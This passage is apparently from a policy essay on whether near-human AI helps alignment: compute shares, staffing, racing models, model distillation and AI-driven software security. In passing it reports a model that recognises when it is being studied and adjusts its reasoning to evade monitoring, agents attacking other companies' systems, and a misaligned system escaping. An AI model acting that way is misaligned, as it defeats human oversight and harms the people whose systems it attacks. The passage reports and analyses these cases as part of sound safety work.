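The near-human system's alignment matters a great deal here because people can check a trusted system's work faster, which raises $r$. If the trust is justified and spot checks let each supervisor cover ten times as much work, the usable research in the example also rises tenfold, without more chips or a longer lead.

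### Would alignment get the computing power?

The calculation also assumes that developers want to use their lead for alignment work. Michael Dickens doubts this in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* (2025). AI companies already employ many human researchers, and only a small minority of them work on alignment. Dickens argues that if it made sense to put most human-level AI on alignment, it would make sense to put most of the human researchers there too. He thinks companies are more likely to divide their AI labour as they divide their staff. He also expects that once one company has human-level AI, the next will be a few months behind at most. The leader will then again say that it has to keep advancing to stay ahead, and will continue to say so until its AI is too powerful.

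The available staffing figures fit this argument, though they are rough. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a March 2026 estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%.

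The search defined safety work broadly, including security and protecting users' mental health, and it counted fellows on temporary contracts. But it probably missed some people. The 11,000 also include staff who do no research, so safety's share of researchers must be higher than its share of all staff. Anthropic objected that the count of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their figures too low, but none of the three companies supplied a better one. Even if the true total were three times as high, it would be only about a tenth of the workforce.

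Figures for AI labour are scarcer. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* (2026), Anthropic uses 6% to 12% of its computing resources, depending on the task, for safety monitoring. Monitoring covers AI already at work and is separate from research on aligning the next system. The company has roughly 30,000 agents, already close to Finnveden's 40,000 researchers, although the agents are not yet as good as human researchers. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of these agents work on alignment, which is what matters for Dickens's argument.

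### OpenAI's promise of 20%

When OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This is the best-known attempt to set alignment's share of compute in advance. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports what happened next, based on half a dozen people who knew the team's work.

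They told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%, only a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between budget meetings. The team published one paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, an early version of the problem that Anthropic later gave to its agents, but the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

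The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. The 20% also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which became a smaller part of its total as the company grew. If OpenAI had provided 20% every year and its total had grown 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, the promised amount would have been just over half a per cent of that total by July 2026.

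Most of Kahn's sources say the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined other board members in firing the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Another source says the problems were there from the beginning. Either way, the promise depended on people inside the company who could insist on it, and Dickens is right to doubt that a company will switch to alignment later just because it planned to.

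### Reasons to expect a better split

In a reply to Dickens, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether alignment needs most of the AI labour. If a company gives alignment 5% of its resources both now and when it has human-level AI, the alignment workforce becomes more capable just as the problem becomes harder, and that may be enough. Alignment research may also benefit more from extra labour than capabilities research does, because it is less limited by chips and some of it is pure theory. People might also find an alignment method that keeps working for ever stronger systems. Most alignment research would then be finished, while capabilities research would continue.

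In a separate online debate, an optimist about the plan put numbers on a similar idea. In the example, AI provides three million years of labour a year, running at 50 times human speed, and a fifth of it goes to alignment while capabilities research continues. Two months of this would yield about what 10,000 top experts could do in eight years, which the optimist thought would probably be enough. But the example assumes that the AI already tries hard to do the right thing, even on work that people can't easily check. The other side objected that this takes for granted much of what the research is supposed to achieve.

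With a constant share, the balance between alignment and capabilities research also depends only on how much AI speeds up each. If alignment is twice as big a job and both speed up equally, alignment still finishes late. Raising alignment's share of AI labour could do more. Under the square-root rule used above, raising it from 5% to 50% would make alignment research about 3.2 times as fast and slow capabilities research by about a quarter. The ratio $s/c$ would rise more than fourfold without any pause, well past the 2 that the earlier arithmetic required. This ignores the limit on checking, and Dickens doubts a company would choose to shift its labour this way.

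Alignment research might be cheap enough that companies do a lot of it anyway. Each agent in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment cost about $22.50 an hour to run, going by the figures in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). At that rate, running 1,000 agents day and night for a year would cost just under $200 million. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, about 400 times as much. But experiments on large models would cost far more, and a company short of computing power will care more about what else it could do with the chips than about the bill.

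Customers also want AI that does what they ask, which gives companies a commercial reason to work on alignment. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model as its best aligned so far. Tom's Hardware reports that in one of the company's computer-use tests, 3.4% of Astra's outcomes were misaligned, compared with 18.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade oversight, it found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor. The model began to recognise when someone was studying it and adjusted its explanations. Because customers notice when an agent deletes the wrong file but few will ever notice whether its reasoning is easy to monitor, commercial demand pays for only part of the work.

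The best argument against Dickens is that companies may change their behaviour when the danger becomes obvious, and in 2026 some did. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments had convinced him in recent months that AI companies must slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development considerably, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group that was no better aligned could take over much of the internet. Slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

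As Mathur describes, Anthropic has since transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now transferring more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. If the estimate of 119 is anywhere near right, the transfers roughly double the number of people on such work. Anthropic will also extend the six-week delay to its next model if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's price can have many causes, but the delay clearly did not drive investors away.

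The companies may have mixed motives for these changes. Experts quoted in the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) thought the two companies were also seeking public favour and trying to shape future regulation before selling shares. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". But transferring senior engineers is some proof that the companies will put safety first, which Dickens asked for in April 2025. It is better evidence than a warning or a promise because it is expensive.

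It is still far from what Finnveden's calculation requires. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of one model but has not stopped capabilities research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. And the extra year or two Amodei wants is several times longer than any American company's lead over its closest rival.

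### The assumption that matters most

The value of a lead seems to depend most on how much AI research people can trust without checking every piece. With Finnveden's other inputs, about 1% of the computing power is enough to keep 300 supervisors busy. A company that kept a promise to use 20% for alignment would mostly produce research that nobody could vouch for. More supervisors, better checking tools, or an AI system that people had good reason to believe was honest would each help more than extra chips. Anthropic's transfer of staff is therefore more useful than it might look next to a workforce of 30,000 agents.

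A longer lead would help in either case, because it gives both supervisors and the AI more time. The split of computing power becomes decisive only once checking no longer limits alignment research. A developer that then gave alignment 5% of its AI labour would give up a lot of research it could use, and Dickens's doubt about companies' priorities would matter much more than it does now.

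## Does a safe near-human system make competitors race harder?

The calculations so far have taken the leader's head start as given. But a near-human system that works well without causing a disaster gives rivals several reasons to speed up. If they do, the head start shrinks, and the leader has to hurry too.

### How one developer's success reaches the others

A visible success shows rivals that the goal is within reach. In early 2024, The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* compared the release of ChatGPT with the 1957 launch of Sputnik, after which the United States spent heavily on its space programme. A year after ChatGPT's release, 01.AI, an eight-month-old Chinese start-up already valued at $1 billion, topped a ranking of open-source models. Some of its technology came from LLaMA, which Meta had released openly. Governments respond too. Tobin reports in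 *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* that Beijing set aside $8.5 billion for young AI start-ups in April 2025.

A safe near-human system gives rivals more reason to catch up, because they can expect more income and fewer obstacles once they do. Banks and hospitals can use a system that reliably does what they ask, and governments have less reason to ban it than a dangerous one.

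Rivals may also fear falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. But unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

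The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the percentage made no difference. The opponent's choices seemed to matter more. After an opponent's unsafe choice, the odds that a player would also choose unsafely were roughly 80% to 90% higher, and players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. The researchers found these patterns only after their planned predictions had failed, so they need retesting. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas real developers have less reason to be careful because other people bear some of the damage.

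The experiment suggests that a safe near-human system could lead competitors to take either more risks or fewer. People took more risks when they were behind, and a leader that pulls ahead puts its rivals in that position. But people also became more careful after seeing an opponent play safely, so a leader whose caution is as visible as its progress might calm the race a little.

### When does it make sense to start?

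Conitzer asks what two rational players would do if each could start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player who starts and causes expected damage $r$ to both players. If both start, each ends up with $1 - 2r$ if the risks add up, or $1 - r$ if the second start adds no risk.

| Do the risks add up? | $r$ | Each player's payoff if both start | Payoffs if one starts (starter, other) | Result |
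|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4, −1/4 | Both start, and both gain |
| Yes | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 | Both start, though both would prefer that neither did |
| Yes | 3/2 | −2 | −1/2, −3/2 | Neither starts |
| No | 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 | Either both start or neither does |

If neither player starts, both get 0. When the risks add together, starting changes a player's own payoff by $1 - r$ whatever the other player does, so both start whenever $r$ is below 1. But they end up better off than if neither had started only when $r$ is below 1/2. When $r$ is between 1/2 and 1, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. At $r = 3/2$, starting does a player more harm than good even if that player has no rival.

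If the danger came from the technology itself, so that either every such process ended in catastrophe or none did, a second process would add no risk. The last row of the table would then have two stable outcomes, because a player should hold back if its rival does but might as well start if its rival has. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing firms, finds the same pattern when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits.

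Conitzer illustrates this with two tenants in a duplex that may be made of extremely flammable material. Neither tenant would light a candle if they lived alone. But if one lights candles anyway, the other's candles won't change whether the house burns down, so the other may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer thinks people could end up in this absurd position through habit, as when the tenants are used to lighting tiny candles without any trouble and the shops now sell only large ones.

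The truth is probably between the two extremes, as Conitzer says. If a second start adds half as much danger as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when $r$ is between 2/3 and 1, and it has two stable outcomes when $r$ is between 1 and 2. Each player holds back regardless of what the other does only when $r$ is above 2.

### A safer system can end restraint

Alignment lowers $r$. Suppose the risks add up and $r$ is 3/2, so neither player starts. If alignment research then halves $r$ to 3/4, both players start, and each gets −1/2 instead of 0. If further research lowers $r$ to 1/4, each gets 1/2. In this version of the game, an advance does the most harm when it brings $r$ to just below 1, where starting is barely worthwhile for each player and both lose almost 1. Alignment has to bring $r$ below 1/2 before both players are better off than if neither had started.

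All this assumes that the players were holding back to begin with. If both were going to start anyway, out of habit or because they didn't believe the risk was real, the same two advances raise each player's payoff from −2 to −1/2 and then to 1/2. Alignment never hurts the two players if their risks don't add together, since at $r = 3/4$ both start and both gain 1/4. It can still hurt people who share the damage but not the benefit, because they were safest when neither player started.

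Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and if the other country does, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%. When the other country rushes, you have a strong reason to rush too, because a win for your country is safer and better for you. But if the other country holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may well be more than winning is worth.

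Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you, a world led by your own country 1, a world led by the other country 0.4, and a shared world 0.7. Rushing alone carries a 50% risk of extinction, so it is worth $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. If neither country rushes, the risk is 10% and the value is $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, so you hold back. If better alignment cuts the risk from your own system from 50% to 20%, rushing alone is worth 0.8, so you rush. The risk of extinction then doubles from 10% to 20%, even though your system is much safer. If you had planned to rush anyway, the same advance would have cut the risk from 50% to 20%.

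With these values, restraint breaks down once the risk of rushing falls below 37%. If the countries mind each other's success less, so that a world led by the other is worth 0.8 and a shared one 0.9, restraint holds until the risk falls below 19%. Less hostile rivals can therefore make more progress on alignment before that progress gives them a reason to race.

Players act on the risk they believe they face, and they may be wrong. If two players in Conitzer's game believe that $r$ is 3/4 when it is really 3/2, both start and each gets −2, the worst result in the table. A system that only looks aligned could cause this mistake. A system that really is aligned could also mislead a rival about the risk of the rival's own system. Suppose the leader has good alignment methods and an $r$ of 1/4, while the rival lacks those methods and has an $r$ of 3/2. If only the leader starts, it gains 3/4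 and the rival loses 1/4. If the rival sees that nothing went wrong and starts too, each loses 3/4. Sharing the alignment methods would prevent this loss, but it would also give the rival a good reason to start.

Developers currently seem to show little restraint that a safe system could remove. Those whose models broke into other companies' systems in 2026 delayed training and releases by weeks or months and then carried on. They look much more like developers who would race despite the danger than ones who would hold back, so for now alignment probably does more to make the race less harmful than to start it. This is also the weak point of Wei Dai's argument about legible problems, which assumes that developers are unlikely to deploy a system while those problems remain unsolved.

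### When do developers spend safety on more risk?

Developers who are already racing choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of $n$ teams has a capability between 0 and $\mu$, drawn at random, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. Enmity, $e$, measures how much teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

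If the teams know each other's capabilities, the best one chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second, divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is twice as far ahead can afford to be twice as careful. When $\mu$ is no larger than $e$, the overall risk of disaster is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}.$$

With two bitter rivals ($n = 2$, $e = 1$) and $\mu = 1$, the risk is 67%. If an advance in alignment halves how much precautions slow a team down, which is equivalent to doubling $\mu$, the risk falls to 42% (a slightly longer formula applies when $\mu$ is larger than $e$). It falls because teams gain less by skimping on safety. But if the advance also attracts three more teams, the risk goes back up to 67%.

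Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If neither team in the first case knew its own capability or the other's, the risk would be 50% instead of 67%. A public demonstration of near-human AI would give every team a much better idea of how its capability compares with the others'.

Robert Trager and four co-authors model a different kind of advance, with a less comforting result. In their model, better safety research makes an AI system less likely to cause a disaster at every level of performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that companies may then push performance further, as drivers with seatbelts may drive faster. Faster driving usually cancels only part of the benefit of seatbelts, but competition can cancel all the benefit of safety research, because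 a company that doesn't push performance further loses ground to one that does.

Safety improvements still reduce risk if companies already push performance as far as they practically can, because those companies can't offset the improvements by taking more risk. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are reckless, while only a large improvement is sure to help when they are fairly careful. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety advance could raise the total risk, but considers this highly unlikely in practice.

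In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe take this last possibility more seriously for races between states. They find that safety improvements can raise the risk of disaster when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technology. For example, suppose a state can deploy a modest system with a 5% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% chance, and will use the powerful one only if its chance is 15% or less. If research lowers the powerful system's chance to 14%, the state switches to it, and the risk people face rises from 5% to 14%. If the state had already been using the powerful system, the same research would have lowered the risk from 20% to 14%.

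The problem in this example comes from the jump between the two systems. Handing most research over to AI may be a similar jump. If so, a modest improvement in alignment could be enough for a careful developer to do it.

These models treat an advance in alignment as a single event. A near-human system that does alignment research would also change how fast safety improves, and that can favour restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can advance at any speed up to a maximum while the safe level of capability rises steadily. Disaster becomes possible once either firm exceeds that level. If the danger beyond it is low, the firms can only end up racing. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, and if it is high, racing is no longer stable. These results agree with Conitzer's game. But faster progress on safety makes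 it easier to keep to a safe pace, because firms that do so can still advance quickly and profit.

Making the systems less dangerous and making safety research faster therefore have opposite effects on how hard firms race. In the model, the speed of safety research is a fraction of the firms' top development speed. Near-human AI raises that fraction only if it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research ($s > c$). Even then, the firms could race when the level of danger is low.

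Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about whether secrecy helps. In their model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and react. AI developers can react too, since they release several models a year, so openness about capabilities probably helps more than it hurts.

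### How long does a lead last?

A rival's distance from the leader affects how much risk it takes. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is far behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, while a very hostile state that is only slightly behind may cut corners because doing so gives it a real chance of winning.

The estimates given earlier put the leading American developers four months to a year ahead of Chinese and freely downloadable models. In early 2024, people in the industry told The Straits Times that China was at least a year behind, and one investor said two to three years. Tobin reported that by July 2025, open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba ranked among the best in the world. These are opinions about different sets of models, so they don't measure one gap over time, but they suggest that the lead has shrunk even though the United States restricted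 sales of advanced chips to China throughout.

One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a strong model's answers. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, gives an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to a team short of chips because the team pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it repeatedly.

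Some of this copying is very large in scale. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, Just Security reports. In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning naming six Chinese companies. The agencies said distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

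Chinese officials disagree. In talks in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique, NDTV reports. They said they were open to acting against cases that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. China's embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, according to TechRadar. Distillation is also legal and common outside China, but doing it through 24,000 fraudulent accounts is not standard practice.

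Distillation can help competitors follow a leading model closely, but probably not overtake it. It can't reproduce all of the leading model's abilities, and the student model still needs a lot of computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubts the copied abilities will hold up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking such campaigns.

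A rival can learn more from stolen secrets than from a model's answers. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Such secrets could include training methods, which a rival can't read directly from a model's output.

Making a near-human system safe increases its exposure to copying, because a developer is more likely to sell access to a system it trusts. Rivals could then collect training data through any customer account. A developer that distrusted the system might keep it inside the company, where outsiders can't question it. The copies may not be as safe as the original. A rival that wants coding skill will select examples of good code, and has no particular reason to select examples of the model refusing a request or admitting a mistake. It could end up with much of the leader's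 ability and little of its alignment, like the rival in the earlier example whose $r$ stayed at 3/2. The leader could reduce this danger by keeping its best system for internal research, but it would lose the income that pays for its chips.

### A cautious developer in front

If somebody is going to be first, it may be better for it to be a careful developer. Anthropic argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. Other developers may also copy the leader's safety practices, and the leader sees new dangers early and can tell governments about them. For example, outsiders could not have collected Anthropic's figures on how much AI speeds up its own research.

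There is some evidence that a leader's warnings influence others. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools for slowing down. But the first joint commitment after that, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, did not slow anybody. Six leading AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, signed it on September 29. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties.

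Gan's own model suggests how much that omission could matter. In it, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three companies spent 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance would fall to about 54%. If they all moved at the pace that is best for them jointly, the race would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less. The inputs come from an illustrative scenario, so the percentages are not forecasts.

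Whether it helps to have a careful developer ahead also depends on how careful it is. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that divide their computing power between performance and safety. Giving one developer cheaper computing power usually makes disaster less likely if that developer takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but often makes disaster more likely if it is only somewhat more careful. A small advantage can lower overall safety, while a very large one puts the others out of contention and lets the leader concentrate on safety. Near-human AI is a large advantage for whoever has it first, but only until others have it too.

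Critics doubt that the supposedly careful developers are careful enough for this argument to apply. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post that Conitzer quotes, Coxon said that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". On this view, a developer that has to stay in front to keep its influence must match its rivals' speed, and those rivals are racing against its progress.

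Anthropic had answered this kind of criticism three months earlier. It wrote that a pause by one company would change who leads but would not get governments and other developers to decide together what to do. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A player in the last row of Conitzer's table reasons the same way, holding back if the rival does and starting otherwise. If the real game is like that row, such a promise is valuable because two players who make it and believe each other can both stop. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the promise would not be enough, since each player would still gain by breaking it.

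The case for a careful leader is strongest when the developer is far ahead and far more careful than anyone else. No company clearly meets either condition today. The leading American companies are only months apart, and models from both Anthropic and OpenAI have attacked or misused other people's systems. A company that doesn't clearly meet these conditions may still do some good by staying in front, mainly by informing governments and giving away alignment methods. But it can't count on competitors slowing down to follow its example.

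## Can it strengthen the world's defences before stronger systems arrive?

Even if competitors keep racing, a near-human system could help people prepare for stronger ones. It could find and fix software flaws, speed up research on vaccines and detecting new diseases, improve forecasts of threats, and help countries check that others are keeping an AI agreement. A later system that was misaligned or used to do harm would then have fewer weaknesses to exploit. Bostrom wanted a similar ordering, with defences in place before the weapons they protect against.

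### Which threats could better defences stop?

Better defences help most against attackers of limited ability, such as criminals using AI, or a rogue AI no more capable than the systems defending against it. A superintelligence might find weaknesses that near-human AI had missed, and it would need only one. Suppose a computer system has $n$ flaws and an attacker has a chance $q$ of finding each of them. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is

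$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Suppose an attacker has an independent chance $q$ of exploiting each flaw in a system. If near-human AI cuts the number of flaws from 100 to 5, the attacker's chance of getting in falls from 87% to 10% when $q = 2\%$, but the attacker is still practically certain to get in when $q = 90\%$.

A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is a defence that rules out whole classes of flaw at once, however clever the attacker is. Such proofs used to take too much labour for most software, but AI could greatly reduce that labour. However, a proof covers only what people thought to specify, and an attacker could still target the hardware or deceive an employee.

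The defences most relevant to superintelligence are probably those that work before one exists. Better security around chips and data centres makes it harder for a misaligned near-human system to escape, or for thieves to copy it. Better monitoring could catch a misaligned successor while it is still weak, and better ways of verifying compliance with agreements could reveal a secret attempt to build something stronger. These measures could stop or delay the building of an uncontrollable superintelligence, though none would defeat one that already existed.

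Forecasting could help with both kinds of threat. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could predict when and how malicious actors might attack. If forecasting is easier to automate than the abilities that help people make weapons, faster AI research would leave the world better defended at each level of danger. They add that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, in which case faster AI research would leave the world worse defended.

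### Finding flaws is now easier than fixing them

Software security is the best test so far of the case for early defence. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure important software. It kept the model from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

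Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. One flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The wolfSSL maintainers fixed it, but by May 22 maintainers across all the projects had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic concluded that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, report and fix flaws, rather than by how fast flaws could be found.

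The backlog has grown since then. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 fixes (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026). The share fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but Anthropic was reporting about 650 flaws a month while maintainers were fixing about 100. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the other 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Claude models had found.

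Not all of these reports describe real flaws. The outside firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, though Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent more than 3,000 other reports straight to maintainers without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and found that 19 of the first 34 he analysed weren't vulnerabilities.

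Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes Stenberg's experience and a harsher verdict from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck. Garrity counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them new since September, and wrote that fixes had stalled. That seems too strong, because Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes in September, as VulnCheck itself noted, and about 200 more by November. But his complaint that the work of sorting reports is shifting onto volunteers fits the evidence well.

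Companies fix their own code much faster. Business customers used another Anthropic tool, Claude Security, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Microsoft had shipped over 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). These companies have paid staff and don't need a volunteer's approval, but their fixes protect only the people who install them.

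Defenders may not need to fix every software flaw, but they can't be sure in advance which ones attackers will exploit. Researchers and companies had disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026 by November, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said the number of exploited flaws had not grown year over year in the first half of 2026, and saw this as a sign of hype. It could also mean that attackers had not yet caught up.

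### Hurried patches and the November outages

Installing fixes faster risks causing outages. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes a security executive who says emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. The article appeared during a run of outages in mid-November, which some experts and officials linked to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The evidence for that link is stronger for some outages than for others.

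| Outage | Explanation given | Link to hurried patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, November 12 | A defect in a fix from July, heavy traffic, and 14% of capacity offline | Unclear, since Microsoft has not said what the fix was for |
| US air traffic network, November 13 | A bad router installation in Arkansas | None known |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | A software bug | Unknown |
| National Security Agency (NSA) classified network, November 17 | Routine maintenance | The director of national intelligence blamed patching |

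The NSA case is the clearest. AI had recently helped find widespread flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. According to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, said patching these flaws had left some systems, including the NSA's, unable to restart properly.

The two most disruptive outages fit the theory less well. Microsoft's defect had gone unnoticed for months, and a separate mechanism for containing failures also broke down, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). The air traffic failure happened during an equipment upgrade. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that a technician went ahead with the installation without knowing the main fibre-optic line had a fault.

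Officials and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a connection between the outages. But Hanson (2026) points out in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that no federal agency has published an account examining them together. The board that used to review major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025.

Faster attackers give defenders a reason to accept a higher risk of outages. Suppose a company can install a patch today with a 2% chance of an outage, or test it for a week and cut that chance to 0.5%. If attackers have a 0.1% chance of breaking in on each day of testing, waiting carries a total risk of about 1.2%, so testing is better. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, waiting carries a total risk of about 7.5%, so the company should install the patch immediately. This assumes an outage and a break-in are equally bad. If a break-in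 is worse, the case for installing immediately is stronger.

### When the flaw is in the mathematics

A software patch can't repair encryption if the mathematics behind it fails. Much of today's encryption relies on problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so governments and companies are moving to new methods. The main ones use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position.

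Researchers have started using AI to test these methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that researchers using Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK also relies on lattices, and its designers had submitted it to a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. The researchers also found a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but it works only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affects systems in use.

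A better attack on the mathematics behind an encryption method can simultaneously weaken every system that uses it. Suppose the best known attack takes $2^n$ steps, where $n$ is the size of the problem, and AI finds one that takes only $n^{\log_2 n}$. At $n = 1{,}000$, the number of steps falls from about $10^{301}$ to $10^{30}$. That is still a huge amount of computing, but further refinements could make the attack practical.

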